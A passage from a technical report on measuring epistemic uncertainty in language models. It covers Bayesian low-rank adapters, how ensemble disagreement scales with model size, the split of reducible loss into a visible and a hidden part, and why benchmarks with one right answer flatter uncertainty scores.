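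Ordinary adapters are also an easy baseline to beat. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on the small WinoGrande dataset, the ordinary adapter had a negative log-likelihood of 2.75, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving both options a 50% probability every time. The adapter was right 68% of the time, so the high loss must come from extreme confidence in its mistakes, and almost anything that made its predictions less extreme would have lowered the loss.

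Temperature scaling does only that. It has no members that could disagree, so it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. Yet on the harder set of school science questions, it reduced the calibration error from 26.1 to 4.6 points, the lowest of any method in that comparison. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned models on elementary science and tested them on computer science, engineering, law and health. The ordinary adapter's calibration error averaged 35.5 points over the four subjects. Temperature scaling reduced it to about 18, the Laplace method to 17, BLoB to 19 and Bayesian-LoRA to 15.

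So most of the improvement required no estimate of epistemic uncertainty, although Bayesian-LoRA kept a small lead on the unfamiliar subjects. On law, one of those subjects, its negative log-likelihood of 1.42 was the best of all the methods, but still worse than the 1.39 that comes from giving each of four options a probability of 25%.

### Tests beyond multiple choice

Sorted by the form of the answer, the adapter benchmarks look like this:

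| Form of answer | Benchmarks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| One of two options | WinoGrande, BoolQ | Lin and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| One of several options | CommonsenseQA, ARC, OpenBookQA, MMLU | *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*; Balabanov and Linander; Lin and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| A keyword in a generated reply | Eight commonsense datasets | Coscia and colleagues (accuracy only) |
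| A short string | TriviaQA | Zhang and colleagues |
| A worked solution with a final answer | MATH | Lin and colleagues |
| The next token of an existing text | WikiText-2 | Lin and colleagues |
| A whole text with many acceptable versions | None | None |

The test on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, comes closest to ordinary language modelling. The model predicts each next token in an article, and the experimenter checks how much probability it gave to the correct one. Bayesian-LoRA lowered the negative log-likelihood from 1.75 to 1.66, so it gave the correct token about 9% more probability on a typical prediction. The calibration error was already low and fell only from 1.48 to 1.41 points. On the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy, the error fell from 1.60 to 1.26 points.

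These results show that the method also works when the model predicts over a full vocabulary instead of a few answer letters, but not that it can detect epistemic uncertainty in text the model generates. At every step the model received the real article up to that point, so it never had to continue from its own mistakes. The test also scored only the averaged prediction, which doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

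Lin and colleagues ran their largest tests on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They used a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model that has about 3 billion parameters active for each token. On the 14-billion-parameter model, Bayesian-LoRA reduced the calibration error over the written reasoning from 12.2 to 5.8 points, and the share of correct final answers rose from 49.8% to 51.1%. The models write long solutions to these problems, but each problem still has a single correct answer.

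Zhang and colleagues call their TriviaQA test open-ended, but it is closed-form question answering under the definitions used earlier, because trivia questions have short, known answers. The model wrote its answers freely, with a different sampled adapter for each one, and its confidence was the share of answers that matched exactly. DALorRA reached an AUROC of 82.1%, against 81.9% for BLoB, which is well within the variation between runs. Exact matching would fail on longer answers, because two good paragraphs almost never have identical wording. The comparison also left out an ordinary adapter sampled several times, so the results don't separate disagreement caused by the adapter's posterior from disagreement caused by random sampling of words. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly tasks with fixed answers, and leave open-ended generation to future work.

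Uncertainty estimates can also be tested by whether they lead to better decisions. Felicioni and colleagues did this for comment moderation, but without adapters. They updated all the weights of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and ran one task on a version with 1.5 billion. The reward was 1 for publishing a harmless comment, −0.5 for publishing a toxic one, and 0.5 for not publishing. Publishing therefore has the higher expected reward only if the comment has more than a two-thirds chance of being harmless.

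A program that always chose the action with the higher predicted reward sometimes started publishing too little early on, and then got too little feedback to correct the mistake. Sampling from an approximate posterior made it try publishing more often when its predictions were uncertain. A Laplace approximation over the last layer gave the best decisions on all four datasets, while dropout did better than always choosing the higher predicted reward on only two. These results are better evidence of useful epistemic uncertainty than a calibration score, because the program had to use its uncertainty to decide what to learn. However, it had only two possible actions and a known reward for each, whereas a writer has many more choices and no known rewards.

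### What adapter uncertainty covers

All of these methods hold the pretrained weights fixed and measure doubt about the fine-tuning. In Bayesian terms, they approximate

p(adapter weights | fine-tuning data, pretrained weights)

and not the posterior over all of the model's weights given everything it has read. Suppose pretraining has left a model with the false belief that Vänern is in Norway, and the fine-tuning data contain nothing about lakes. Every adapter then builds on the same mistake. The adapters may well all answer "Norway", and the mutual information will be close to zero.

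In an adapter ensemble, B begins at zero, so every member is identical to the pretrained model before the first training step. The mutual information is therefore exactly zero for every question, including those the model cannot answer. A true posterior would be at its widest at this point, because there are no fine-tuning data yet. The members can only start to disagree through training, and Balabanov and Linander found that disagreement on wrongly answered science questions increased as the members overfitted. BLoB also starts with zero mutual information if B is zero, because random changes to A have no effect when multiplied by zero.

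Balabanov and Linander's prior, centred on the pretrained weights, allows for some doubt about those weights. But they set its width with a single number, chosen from four candidates by performance on held-out questions. That number contains no information about which facts the pretraining text covered well and which it hardly mentioned. The low rank restricts the uncertainty further. Coscia and colleagues point out that their noise stays within the space of outputs that B can produce. At rank 8, that space covers at most 8 of the 4,096 directions in which a layer's output could vary.

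The uncertainty that fine-tuning introduces is still worth measuring. Lin and colleagues note that pretrained models are often reasonably well calibrated but become overconfident when developers fine-tune them on small datasets. Adapter methods can correct much of this overconfidence, which makes them useful to a developer who has taught a model a specialised task from a few thousand examples. They are much less suited to finding gaps in what the model learned from its pretraining text, which supplies most of the facts in its output.

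## Do findings from small models hold for large ones?

An ensemble can reveal gaps in what a model learned from its pretraining text only if its members differ in their pretraining, and almost nobody can afford to pretrain several large models. Researchers have instead measured how disagreement between ensemble members changes as small and medium-sized networks grow, and extrapolated the trend to large ones. In most of these measurements, members disagree less when the networks are larger. This may be because larger networks have fewer gaps in what they learned, or because disagreement reveals a smaller share of those gaps.

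### Why averages agree with each other

Kirsch starts with ensembles of ensembles, which divide separately trained networks into groups and treat each group's averaged prediction as a single member. The larger the groups, the less these members disagree.

This follows from the law of large numbers. Every group average estimates the average prediction of all the networks that this training procedure could produce. If the networks' probabilities for "yes" have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the averages of groups of 12 have a standard deviation of 20/√12 ≈ 5.8 points. For small differences, mutual information is roughly proportional to the variance, so averaging in groups of 12 reduces it about twelvefold. As the groups grow without limit, it approaches zero.

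No network has learned anything in the process. The total disagreement has two parts:

disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

Larger groups move disagreement from the first part to the second, and someone who sees only the group averages can't measure the second.

Kirsch tested this with 24 Wide-ResNet-28-1 image classifiers, trained separately on CIFAR-10. He compared the single networks with 12 groups of two, 8 groups of three, and so on up to 2 groups of twelve, and used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. As the groups grew, the mutual information on these photographs concentrated near zero, and the AUROC for telling them from CIFAR-10 images slowly fell. The fall was modest, but Kirsch considers it large enough to separate the best methods from simple baselines.

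This experiment exaggerates the effect because the number of groups also changed. With S groups, the measured disagreement is on average about (S − 1)/S of what a very large number of groups would show. That is 96% for 24 groups but 50% for two, so part of the fall comes from having fewer groups. In a simpler test, on four noisy points from a sine curve, Kirsch kept the number of groups at ten and raised their size from 1 to 64. The disagreement still collapsed. It also collapsed for random forests, so the effect isn't specific to neural networks.

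### Wide networks and hidden averaging

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may do something similar internally. Each layer adds up the outputs of many units, and this could average out the differences between the units before they reach the network's final output. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles.

The theory of infinitely wide networks offers a partial parallel. Under suitable conditions, these networks all learn the same function regardless of their random initialization, so an ensemble of them would show no disagreement. Kirsch calls the connection speculative. It also depends on the initialization, because infinitely wide networks whose initial outputs are random can still disagree on inputs away from the training data.

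He repeated an experiment by Fellaji and Pennerath to look for the effect in real networks. He trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST digits, starting with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and widening both by a factor of up to 128. The unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothes. The second column shows how much higher the mutual information was, on average, for clothes than for digits.

| Width | Gap in mutual information | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, total entropy |
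|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.188 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×4 | 0.169 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| ×8 | 0.144 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| ×32 | 0.099 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| ×128 | 0.100 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

The gap shrank by almost half while accuracy stayed about the same, yet detection got slightly better. This is possible because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. The collapse would do more harm to a system that uses a fixed threshold. If the system refers an input to a person whenever disagreement exceeds a value chosen on a small network, it may refer far fewer inputs after an upgrade to a larger one.

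MNIST may also be too easy to reveal a problem. Fellaji and Pennerath found that similar networks were significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs when trained on CIFAR-10.

If the averaging hypothesis is right, the lost disagreement should still exist inside a wide network. Kirsch took one MNIST network of width ×64 and trained ten masks, each keeping a different part of its weights. The ten partial networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained ones. But he had trained the masks to be as different as possible, and removing weights can cause disagreement simply by damaging the network. When he scored both by entropy, the extracted ensemble was also worse than the intact network at detecting images of clothes. For large pretrained image models, he used a simpler method that compares the predictions from different parts of the picture before the network averages them. The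 results were mixed. He concludes that the experiments fit his hypothesis but do not prove it.

### Power laws for uncertainty

Developers of language models use small training runs to predict the loss of large ones. They can do this because loss tends to follow a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size cuts the reducible part of the loss by the same factor. Uncertainty estimates might also follow a power law. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, looked for such laws mainly in image classifiers.

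Rosso and colleagues trained networks on growing shares of a dataset and estimated uncertainty with dropout, ensembles of five or ten networks, and Markov chain sampling. Most of the results followed power laws. In a toy problem with two classes, the trend from training sets of up to a few thousand points accurately predicted the epistemic uncertainty after about a million. They conclude that even large datasets typically leave some epistemic uncertainty, and use this to defend Bayesian methods against the objection that big data makes them unnecessary.

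However, the exponents varied unpredictably with the experimental design, and sometimes the trend even reversed. When Rosso and colleagues combined dropout with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that steers the model towards flat regions of the loss landscape, the epistemic estimate rose as they added data. More data should on average reduce ignorance, so this estimate must partly reflect the training method.

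The same thing happened with the size of the network:

| Method | Networks | Epistemic estimate as size grows |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference (the IVON optimiser) | ResNets, 11.7 to 60.2 million parameters | Rises |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The same ResNets | Flat or weak trend |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Vision transformers | Falls slowly |

Rosso and colleagues suggest that extra parameters in the ResNets mostly add redundant ways of computing the same function, and that larger transformers form smoother representations, which vary less between dropout runs. Whatever the explanation, a trend found with one method and architecture can't be carried over to another, and all of these models were image classifiers.

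Their tests on language models were smaller. They trained a GPT-2 model to add numbers modulo 97, where every problem has a single answer, and uncertainty followed clear power laws in the amount of data only after very long training. They also fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, using a Laplace approximation over its adapter. When the model judged whether two questions were duplicates or answered school science questions, its uncertainty stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used.

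Rosso and colleagues attribute the flat result to the huge amount of pretraining data, compared with which the fine-tuning set is tiny. That may be right, but a Laplace approximation over an adapter covers only the adapter's weights. It would normally narrow as fine-tuning data accumulate, as it did in their experiments with small networks. The result could also be flat because the prior determined most of the spread. Neither explanation makes the estimate a good guide to Phi-2's epistemic uncertainty.

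### Reducible loss and its hidden part

All these studies measure disagreement and treat it as epistemic uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, ask how much of a model's ignorance disagreement can show in the first place. They start from the usual loss on the next token. On average,

loss = E + average KL(true probabilities ‖ model's probabilities)

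where E is the irreducible loss, the entropy of the text itself given what came before. The second term is the reducible loss. It is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that reducible loss correctly measures the average epistemic uncertainty of a calibrated model. A calibrated model can still lack information about the next word. For example, a model that ignores the context and always gives each word its overall frequency in the language is perfectly calibrated, but it misses everything the context reveals. For a calibrated model, the reducible loss equals this missing information.

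Now take an ensemble and pool its predictions. Instead of averaging the members' probabilities, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues average the logarithms, convert back, and divide by a constant Z so that the results add up to 1. The average member's reducible loss then splits into two parts:

average member loss − E = (average member loss − pool loss) + (pool loss − E)

The pool's loss cancels on the right-hand side, so the equation holds for any ensemble. The first bracket is the improvement from pooling, and the second is the pool's remaining error.

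The first bracket depends only on how much the members disagree. If the next token is y, each member's loss is −log q(y), where q(y) is its probability for y. The pool's loss is the average of these losses plus log Z, whatever y is, so pooling improves on the average by −log Z. This improvement is zero exactly when all the members agree, and it is the part of the reducible loss that we can calculate from the predictions alone. Calculating the second bracket requires the true probabilities, which we don't know.

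The yes/no question from the start of the report shows how the two parts can differ. The losses are in bits.

| Members' probabilities of "yes" | True probability | Reducible loss | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 90% | 1.27 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 90% and 90% | 50% | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |

For the first row, Z is √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6, and −log₂ 0.6 = 0.74. The members in the first and last rows are equally wrong on average, but only those in the first row disagree with each other.

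Ensemble members share errors for several reasons. If the network is too small to represent some pattern in the language, every copy will miss it, and Bayesian averaging over the weights won't help because no setting of them is right. Members trained on the same text also lack the same facts. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore interpret the power laws found by Rosso and colleagues as describing only the part of epistemic uncertainty that shows up as disagreement between members.

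### How disagreement can shrink and still reveal more

To measure both parts, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used three existing open families of language models, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, in which several models of the same size differ only in their random seed. They also paired models of similar size from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen family. Finally, they trained their own character-level models, which predict one byte of text at a time and are small enough to train repeatedly.

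They tested the models on 96 passages from a web crawl of August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had seen the text before. Both parts fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters N:

visible part ∝ N^−γ, hidden part ∝ N^−α

| Family | Members | Parameters per member | γ (visible) | α (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8 to 10 | 70 to 405 million | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 3 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.16 | 0.24 |
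| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 3 | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Qwen pairs | 2 | 0.5 to 15 billion | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Delphi | 3 | 0.4 to 9.7 billion | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Character-level models | 2 or 3 | 0.9 to 170 million | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Disagreement, the visible part of the ignorance, falls with model size with exponents from about 0.08 to 0.20, so it is 17% to 37% lower in a model ten times larger. The hidden part is 32% to 53% lower. Because the hidden part shrinks faster in every family, a larger share of the remaining ignorance is visible as models grow.

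In Delphi, disagreement fell from 0.031 to 0.016 nats per byte between 447 million and 9.7 billion parameters. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If E is 0.317, the best estimate from the fits, the average member's reducible loss fell from 0.348 to 0.129. Disagreement fell by 48% and reducible loss by 63%, so the visible share rose from 8.9% to 12.6%.

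So disagreement can fall, as in Kirsch's collapse, and yet become a better estimate of ignorance, as long as ignorance falls faster. But 12.6% is still a small share. Extending the fitted curves to a trillion parameters gives between 13% and 33%, depending on the model family, so disagreement would not capture two-thirds or more of the reducible loss even at that size.

The projection is highest for the Qwen pairs, which combine models from different generations. Because the two models differ in training data and method, comparing them may reveal errors that models trained the same way would share. The comparison is also harder to interpret, because the two models are not equally good.

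Ravanbakhsh and colleagues link the slow fall in disagreement to difficult tokens. They sorted tokens into six groups by the entropy of predictions from a separate model, OLMo-7B. As Pythia models grew, disagreement fell quickly on low-entropy tokens but persisted on high-entropy ones, which accounted for a growing share of the total disagreement. The researchers do not explain why the sum of these effects should follow a power law.

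More data and more context affected disagreement less than they would in a simple Bayesian model, whose uncertainty would narrow in proportion to the amount of data. In the character-level models, disagreement changed little after about 25 bytes of training text per parameter. In the Qwen pairs, it dropped substantially over the first few tokens of context and then depended only weakly on context length, up to 32,768 tokens. On specialised text, such as chess games, chemical formulas and folk tunes, disagreement was higher but still fell as the models got larger.

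These figures are averages, and a useful score also has to show where a model is ignorant. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model in place of the truth and tested how well different scores predicted the smaller models' error at each position in the text. The table gives the share of the variance in that error that each score explained, for the largest models in each family:

| Family | Disagreement | Entropy of one member |
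|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 35% | 27% |
| DataDecide | 27% | 13% |
| Qwen | 54% | 10% |
| Delphi | 35% | 12% |

Disagreement also did better than a probe trained on the models' hidden states. In the character-level models, however, entropy did better than disagreement at every size, so the advantage of disagreement seems to appear only in larger models. One weakness of the test is that, for Qwen and Delphi, the stronger model came from the same family as the members, and any error it shared with them would have counted as knowledge.

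### What shared training costs

An ensemble takes less compute to train if a single model is trained partway, then copied, and each copy is trained on the remaining text in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with their character-level models, making the copies after 1, 5, 25 or 125 of the 200 training bytes per parameter. All the weights remained trainable after the split.

They compared the disagreement between the copies with that between fully independent models. If R is the share of disagreement that survives, b the amount of training before the split and T the total, then

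1 − R = 0.857 (b/T)^0.445

If the models share half of their training, 0.5^0.445 is 0.735, and 0.857 × 0.735 = 0.63. About 63% of the disagreement is gone. Because the exponent is close to one half, the loss grows roughly with the square root of the shared portion, and the early part of training is the most costly to share:

| Shared part of training | Predicted loss of disagreement |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
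| 2.5% | 17% |
| 12.5% | 34% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 62.5% | 70% |
| 90% | 82% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the latest split in the data came after 62.5% of training. The formula also fails for copies that share all of their training. These copies are identical, so they should lose 100% of their disagreement, but the formula gives 86%. It probably understates how much disagreement is lost when copies are made late in training.

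Adapters have a further disadvantage because they can change a model only through a few low-rank matrices. After a split at 62.5%, pairs of adapters showed a quarter to half as much disagreement as pairs of copies whose weights could all change. Since 70% of the disagreement between independent models was already lost, adapters kept roughly 8% to 15% of it. Even adapters with a rank of half the layer's width showed less than half as much disagreement as the full copies.

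Gleave and Irving suspected that their reward models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and these measurements make that more plausible. The measurements also give some reason to doubt methods that explore only the area around one trained solution, such as the Laplace approximation. But the experiment used models that predict web text and have at most 170 million parameters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Mühlematter and colleagues that found good diversity in adapter ensembles for classification. That study compared the ensembles with models fine-tuned from a shared network, so it didn't measure what is lost by not pretraining each model separately.

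A possible remedy is to penalize ensemble members for being similar during training, as the repulsive ensembles mentioned earlier do. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added such a penalty, disagreement rose at every model size, but mainly because the members made additional errors. The individual models got worse, which largely cancelled the gain.

### How secure the trend is

The greatest uncertainty concerns E, because nobody knows the true entropy of web text. It can't be higher than the lowest loss that any model has achieved on the same passages, which was 0.334 nats per byte, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. The fits gave a best value of 0.317 and a plausible range down to 0.260. Applying different values to the measured losses of the Delphi models gives these visible shares:

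| Assumed irreducible loss (nats per byte) | 447 million parameters | 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

If E were zero, the visible share would fall with model size instead of rising, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found the same reversal in all four public model families they checked. But it is not credible that E is zero, because a perfect model could then predict every word on the web with certainty. The trend reverses only when E is below about 0.14 to 0.20 nats per byte, depending on the family. We can therefore be fairly confident that the visible share rises with size, but not about how much it rises. If E is 0.260, the share is only about one percentage point higher in a model more than twenty times larger.

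The laws for disagreement and for shared training don't depend on E, but they have other weaknesses. Pythia's disagreement exponent is 0.14 across all five sizes with several seeds but 0.20 across the three largest of them. It also depends on excluding runs with unusually high loss. Larger Delphi models also had more training data, so the Delphi exponents combine the effects of model size and data.

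Even the form of the law is uncertain, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could fit the losses equally well with a single power law for the total reducible loss or with separate laws for its two parts. The first option can't hold indefinitely, since disagreement, which is one of those parts, would eventually exceed the total. Only larger ensembles could show which description is better.

Another assumption is that the models are calibrated. If they aren't, some of the reducible loss is calibration error instead of missing information. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this by trying to improve each model's predictions with corrections that used only the predictions themselves. This reduced the loss of 45 public models by less than 0.34%. A better correction might have reduced it further, so the test gives only a lower bound on the calibration error. The test also covered only base models,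 which are trained to predict text, and not fine-tuned ones, which can be overconfident.

Finally, there are few suitable ensembles. The largest models in the study that differ only in their seed are three with 9.7 billion parameters each. The study also includes two DeepSeek models with 671 billion parameters each, but they share their early training. A projection to a trillion parameters therefore extends the cleanest data by a factor of about 100. In addition, all the measurements are of next-token predictions on text the models did not write, so they don't show how disagreement behaves when a model continues from its own output.

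### One large model or several smaller ones?

An ensemble takes as much compute as a larger single model, and it isn't obvious which is the better use of that compute. Taiga Abe and colleagues argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that a larger single model can match an ensemble's performance. But Konwoo Kim and colleagues showed in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2026) that an ensemble of language models can beat a larger single model when training reuses the same data many times and the regularisation, which limits overfitting, is well tuned.

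Ravanbakhsh and colleagues side with ensembles in the long run, and their argument follows from the power laws. Compare two models of N parameters with one model of 2N parameters, all trained on the same data. Pooling the pair lowers the loss by half the disagreement of a very large ensemble, or (c/2)N^−γ. Doubling the size of a single model lowers it by a(1 − 2^−α)N^−α, where a and c are constants from the fits and α is now the exponent for the average model's loss. If α is larger than γ, the second gain shrinks faster, and the pair wins once N exceeds

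N* = [a(1 − 2^−α) / (c/2)]^(1/(α − γ))

The same holds for ensembles with more members. It also holds when the extra computation for the single model goes into both more parameters and more data, though the crossover then comes later.

Because of the exponent 1/(α − γ), small errors in α or γ move the crossover a long way. Suppose that at a billion parameters, doubling the model helps 2.2 times as much as adding a second one. If α and γ differ by 0.1, the two gains become equal at 2.2¹⁰, or about 2,700, times that size. If the difference is 0.05, the factor is about 7 million. The difference ranges from 0.05 to 0.13 across the fitted families, so the crossover could be anywhere from just beyond today's models to a size that will probably never be built.

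So far, a single larger model has usually had a lower loss than an ensemble of smaller ones. On recent web text, an ensemble of nine Pythia models with 162 million parameters each had a loss of 0.627 nats per byte. Single models with 405 million parameters, trained on the same amount of text, averaged 0.588, even though the ensemble has 3.6 times as many parameters in total. In most comparisons at equal compute, the gap narrowed as the models grew, but the single model still had the lower loss. Ensembles did better in some cases on specialised text, where their members disagree several times as much.

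These results are compatible with both Abe and Kim. While fresh data is plentiful, extra parameters bring large gains, and Abe's conclusion mostly fits the measurements. When the data runs out, a larger model gains less from its size, so pooling becomes relatively more attractive. If Kirsch's hypothesis is right, a single wide network already averages internally, which would be another reason it can compete.

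The comparison is about prediction, however, and the choice is different for someone who wants to measure epistemic uncertainty. A larger single model may have less of it but provides no measure of how much remains. An ensemble measures part of it, but current estimates suggest that this part is small, and much smaller when the members share most of their training.

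## Why has question answering with one right answer been the usual test?

Questions with one right answer are convenient for two reasons. A perfect model would give the right answer a probability of 100%, so any uncertainty in a real model's prediction comes from ignorance, and researchers don't have to separate it from variation among valid answers. A program can also mark thousands of answers automatically by comparing them with a key. When a question has several valid answers, uncertainty no longer comes only from ignorance, and uncertainty scores do much worse.

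### How common these tests are

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty in large language models and sorted the benchmarks by the form of the answer. Counting the entries in each group gives:

| Form of answer | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 18 | MMLU, CommonsenseQA |
| Short answer | 17 | TriviaQA, SQuAD |
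| Long answer | 4 | ELI5, NarrativeQA |
| Open-ended generation | 7 | FActScore, HumanEval |
| Text based on a source | 9 | XSum (summaries), WMT (translation) |

Of the 55 entries, 35 (64%) are multiple-choice or short-answer sets. The HaluEval collection appears in three groups. Two of the seven open-ended sets, HumanEval and MBPP, contain programming problems, whose answers a computer can mark by running the code. But the list doesn't show how often researchers use each benchmark, so the share of experiments that use questions with one right answer could be higher or lower than 64%.

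The papers vary even less in what they use uncertainty scores to predict. Of the 159, 146 test whether a score predicts which answers are correct. Only three test whether it detects questions that are ambiguous, unanswerable or unlike the training data.

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, say that researchers design and evaluate most methods primarily on closed-book factual questions, which a model must answer from memory. This is their judgement rather than a count, but it agrees with the survey. The adapter studies also fit the pattern because they use multiple-choice questions, though summarisation and translation are exceptions.

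### What a single right answer guarantees

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete explanation of why uncertainty scores do well on these tests. It assumes each question has a true probability distribution over answers, and counts different wordings of the same answer as one. Aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of this distribution, and epistemic uncertainty is the reducible loss from the previous section, calculated over whole answers instead of tokens.

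If a question has only one right answer, the true distribution has no entropy, and the epistemic uncertainty is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. A model that gives it 50% has 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, and one that gives it 25% has 2 bits.

When a question has one right answer, high entropy always means that the model doesn't know it. Suppose a model's prediction on a yes/no question has an entropy of at least 0.47 bits. Neither answer, including the right one, can have a probability above 90%, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.15 bits. If the entropy is 1 bit, the epistemic uncertainty is also 1 bit.

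Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confidently wrong. But a model with a low average loss can't be confidently wrong very often. Suppose the average loss is 0.3 bits, and 80% of the predictions give one answer a probability of at least 90%. Each confident mistake leaves a probability of at most 10% for the right answer, so it has a loss of at least 3.32 bits. Such mistakes can therefore occur on at most 0.3/3.32 ≈ 9% of all questions. That is about 11% of the confident predictions, so at least about 89% of them must be right. On unfamiliar questions the average loss may be much higher, and this guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

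The argument extends to ensembles because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. If the members disagree strongly, the average has high entropy, and on a question with one right answer that entropy must come from a lack of knowledge. When the members are well trained and each is confident, the entropy of each member's prediction is close to zero, so mutual information nearly equals total entropy. A test on questions with one right answer therefore can't show whether a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

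### An early test on large models

The best-known early study of large models is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, several hundred times as many as the BERT classifiers used in most tests at the time. In one of their two methods, the model generates an answer and is then asked whether it is true. The probability it assigns to "True" is taken as its confidence.

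The second method, called P(IK) for "I know", adds an extra output to the model and trains that output to predict, from the question alone, how likely the model is to answer correctly. The training labels come from the model's own attempts. If the model answers a question 30 times and is right 20 times, the extra output should learn to predict about 67% for that question.

P(IK) worked well on the kinds of questions it was trained on. After training on trivia, it also partly predicted which problems in other fields the model could solve, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated there.

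The labels record only how often the model is right, not why it is sometimes wrong. If the model guesses the result of a coin toss 30 times, about 15 guesses will be right. If it answers a history question 30 times and its answers are split evenly between the right one and a wrong one, about 15 will also be right. Both questions get a label of 50%, but only the history question shows that the model lacks knowledge. Nearly all errors on trivia questions come from missing knowledge, so P(IK) can serve as an estimate of knowledge there without separating the two causes.

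Questions with several valid answers would cause less trouble for a label that records the share of the model's answers marked correct. If the model names 30 different desert animals and the marker accepts them all, the label is 100%, but entropy would be high.

### What changes with two valid answers

Tomov and colleagues use the question "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", for which Elsa and Anna are both valid answers. They estimate the true distribution as 67% Elsa and 33% Anna by counting passages in Wikipedia. The table compares two possible predictions, first as if only Elsa were right and then with the estimated distribution. All values are in bits.

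| Model's probabilities | Entropy | Epistemic uncertainty if only Elsa is right | Epistemic uncertainty if the true split is 67/33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa 67%, Anna 33% | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Elsa 99%, Anna 1% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.29 |

When a question has one right answer, the prediction with higher entropy also has higher epistemic uncertainty. But when there are two right answers, the prediction with lower entropy has higher epistemic uncertainty, because it gives almost no probability to one of them, while the spread of the higher-entropy prediction exactly matches the variety in the answers.

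No formula that uses only the model's prediction can solve this problem. Any prediction might equal the true distribution, in which case the epistemic uncertainty is zero. But the only right answer might instead be the one the model considers least likely. With four possible answers, the model gives that answer a probability of at most 25%, so the epistemic uncertainty would be at least 2 bits. A score computed only from the prediction would be the same in both cases.

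Ensembles have the same problem. Suppose one of two members is certain of Elsa, the other is certain of Anna, and the true split is 50/50. The mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum, even though the averaged prediction matches the true split exactly.

Disagreement still proves that at least one member has not learned the true distribution, even when the errors cancel in the average, because members that had all learned it would agree. In this example, Tomov and colleagues measure the error of the averaged prediction, but the two members that were certain of different answers were both wrong about the distribution.

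Entropy is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance how much variety a question allows. Tomov and colleagues point out that if we knew all the possible answers were equally valid, entropy would become informative again, but a spread-out prediction would then be a sign of knowledge rather than ignorance.

### Questions with known variety

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several valid answers and an estimate of how probable each answer should be. They took questions from two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, and estimated the distributions as follows:

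1. A language model rewrote each question so that it asked for exactly one answer. For example, "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"
2. It also picked out a keyword, such as "fire triangle".
3. A program searched 65 million short passages from the English Wikipedia for those that contained both the keyword and one of the valid answers.
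4. Another language model checked whether each passage really stated the fact.
5. Each answer's share of the confirmed passages became its true probability.

For the fire triangle, they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, or shares of 35%, 36% and 29%. They discarded any question that had a valid answer with no passages. This left 468 questions from MAQA, with an average true entropy of 1.6 bits, and 2,553 from AmbigQA, with an average of 0.9 bits. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

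They then drew 30 answers per question from each of six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, grouped the answers by meaning and compared the result with the true distribution. An uncertainty score did well if it gave higher values to questions on which this gap was larger. The measure reads like an AUROC. TriviaQA served as the comparison with one right answer. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B, except for the last row, which uses an ensemble of three different models:

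| Uncertainty score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning) | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Change in the answer after the prompt suggests another one | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
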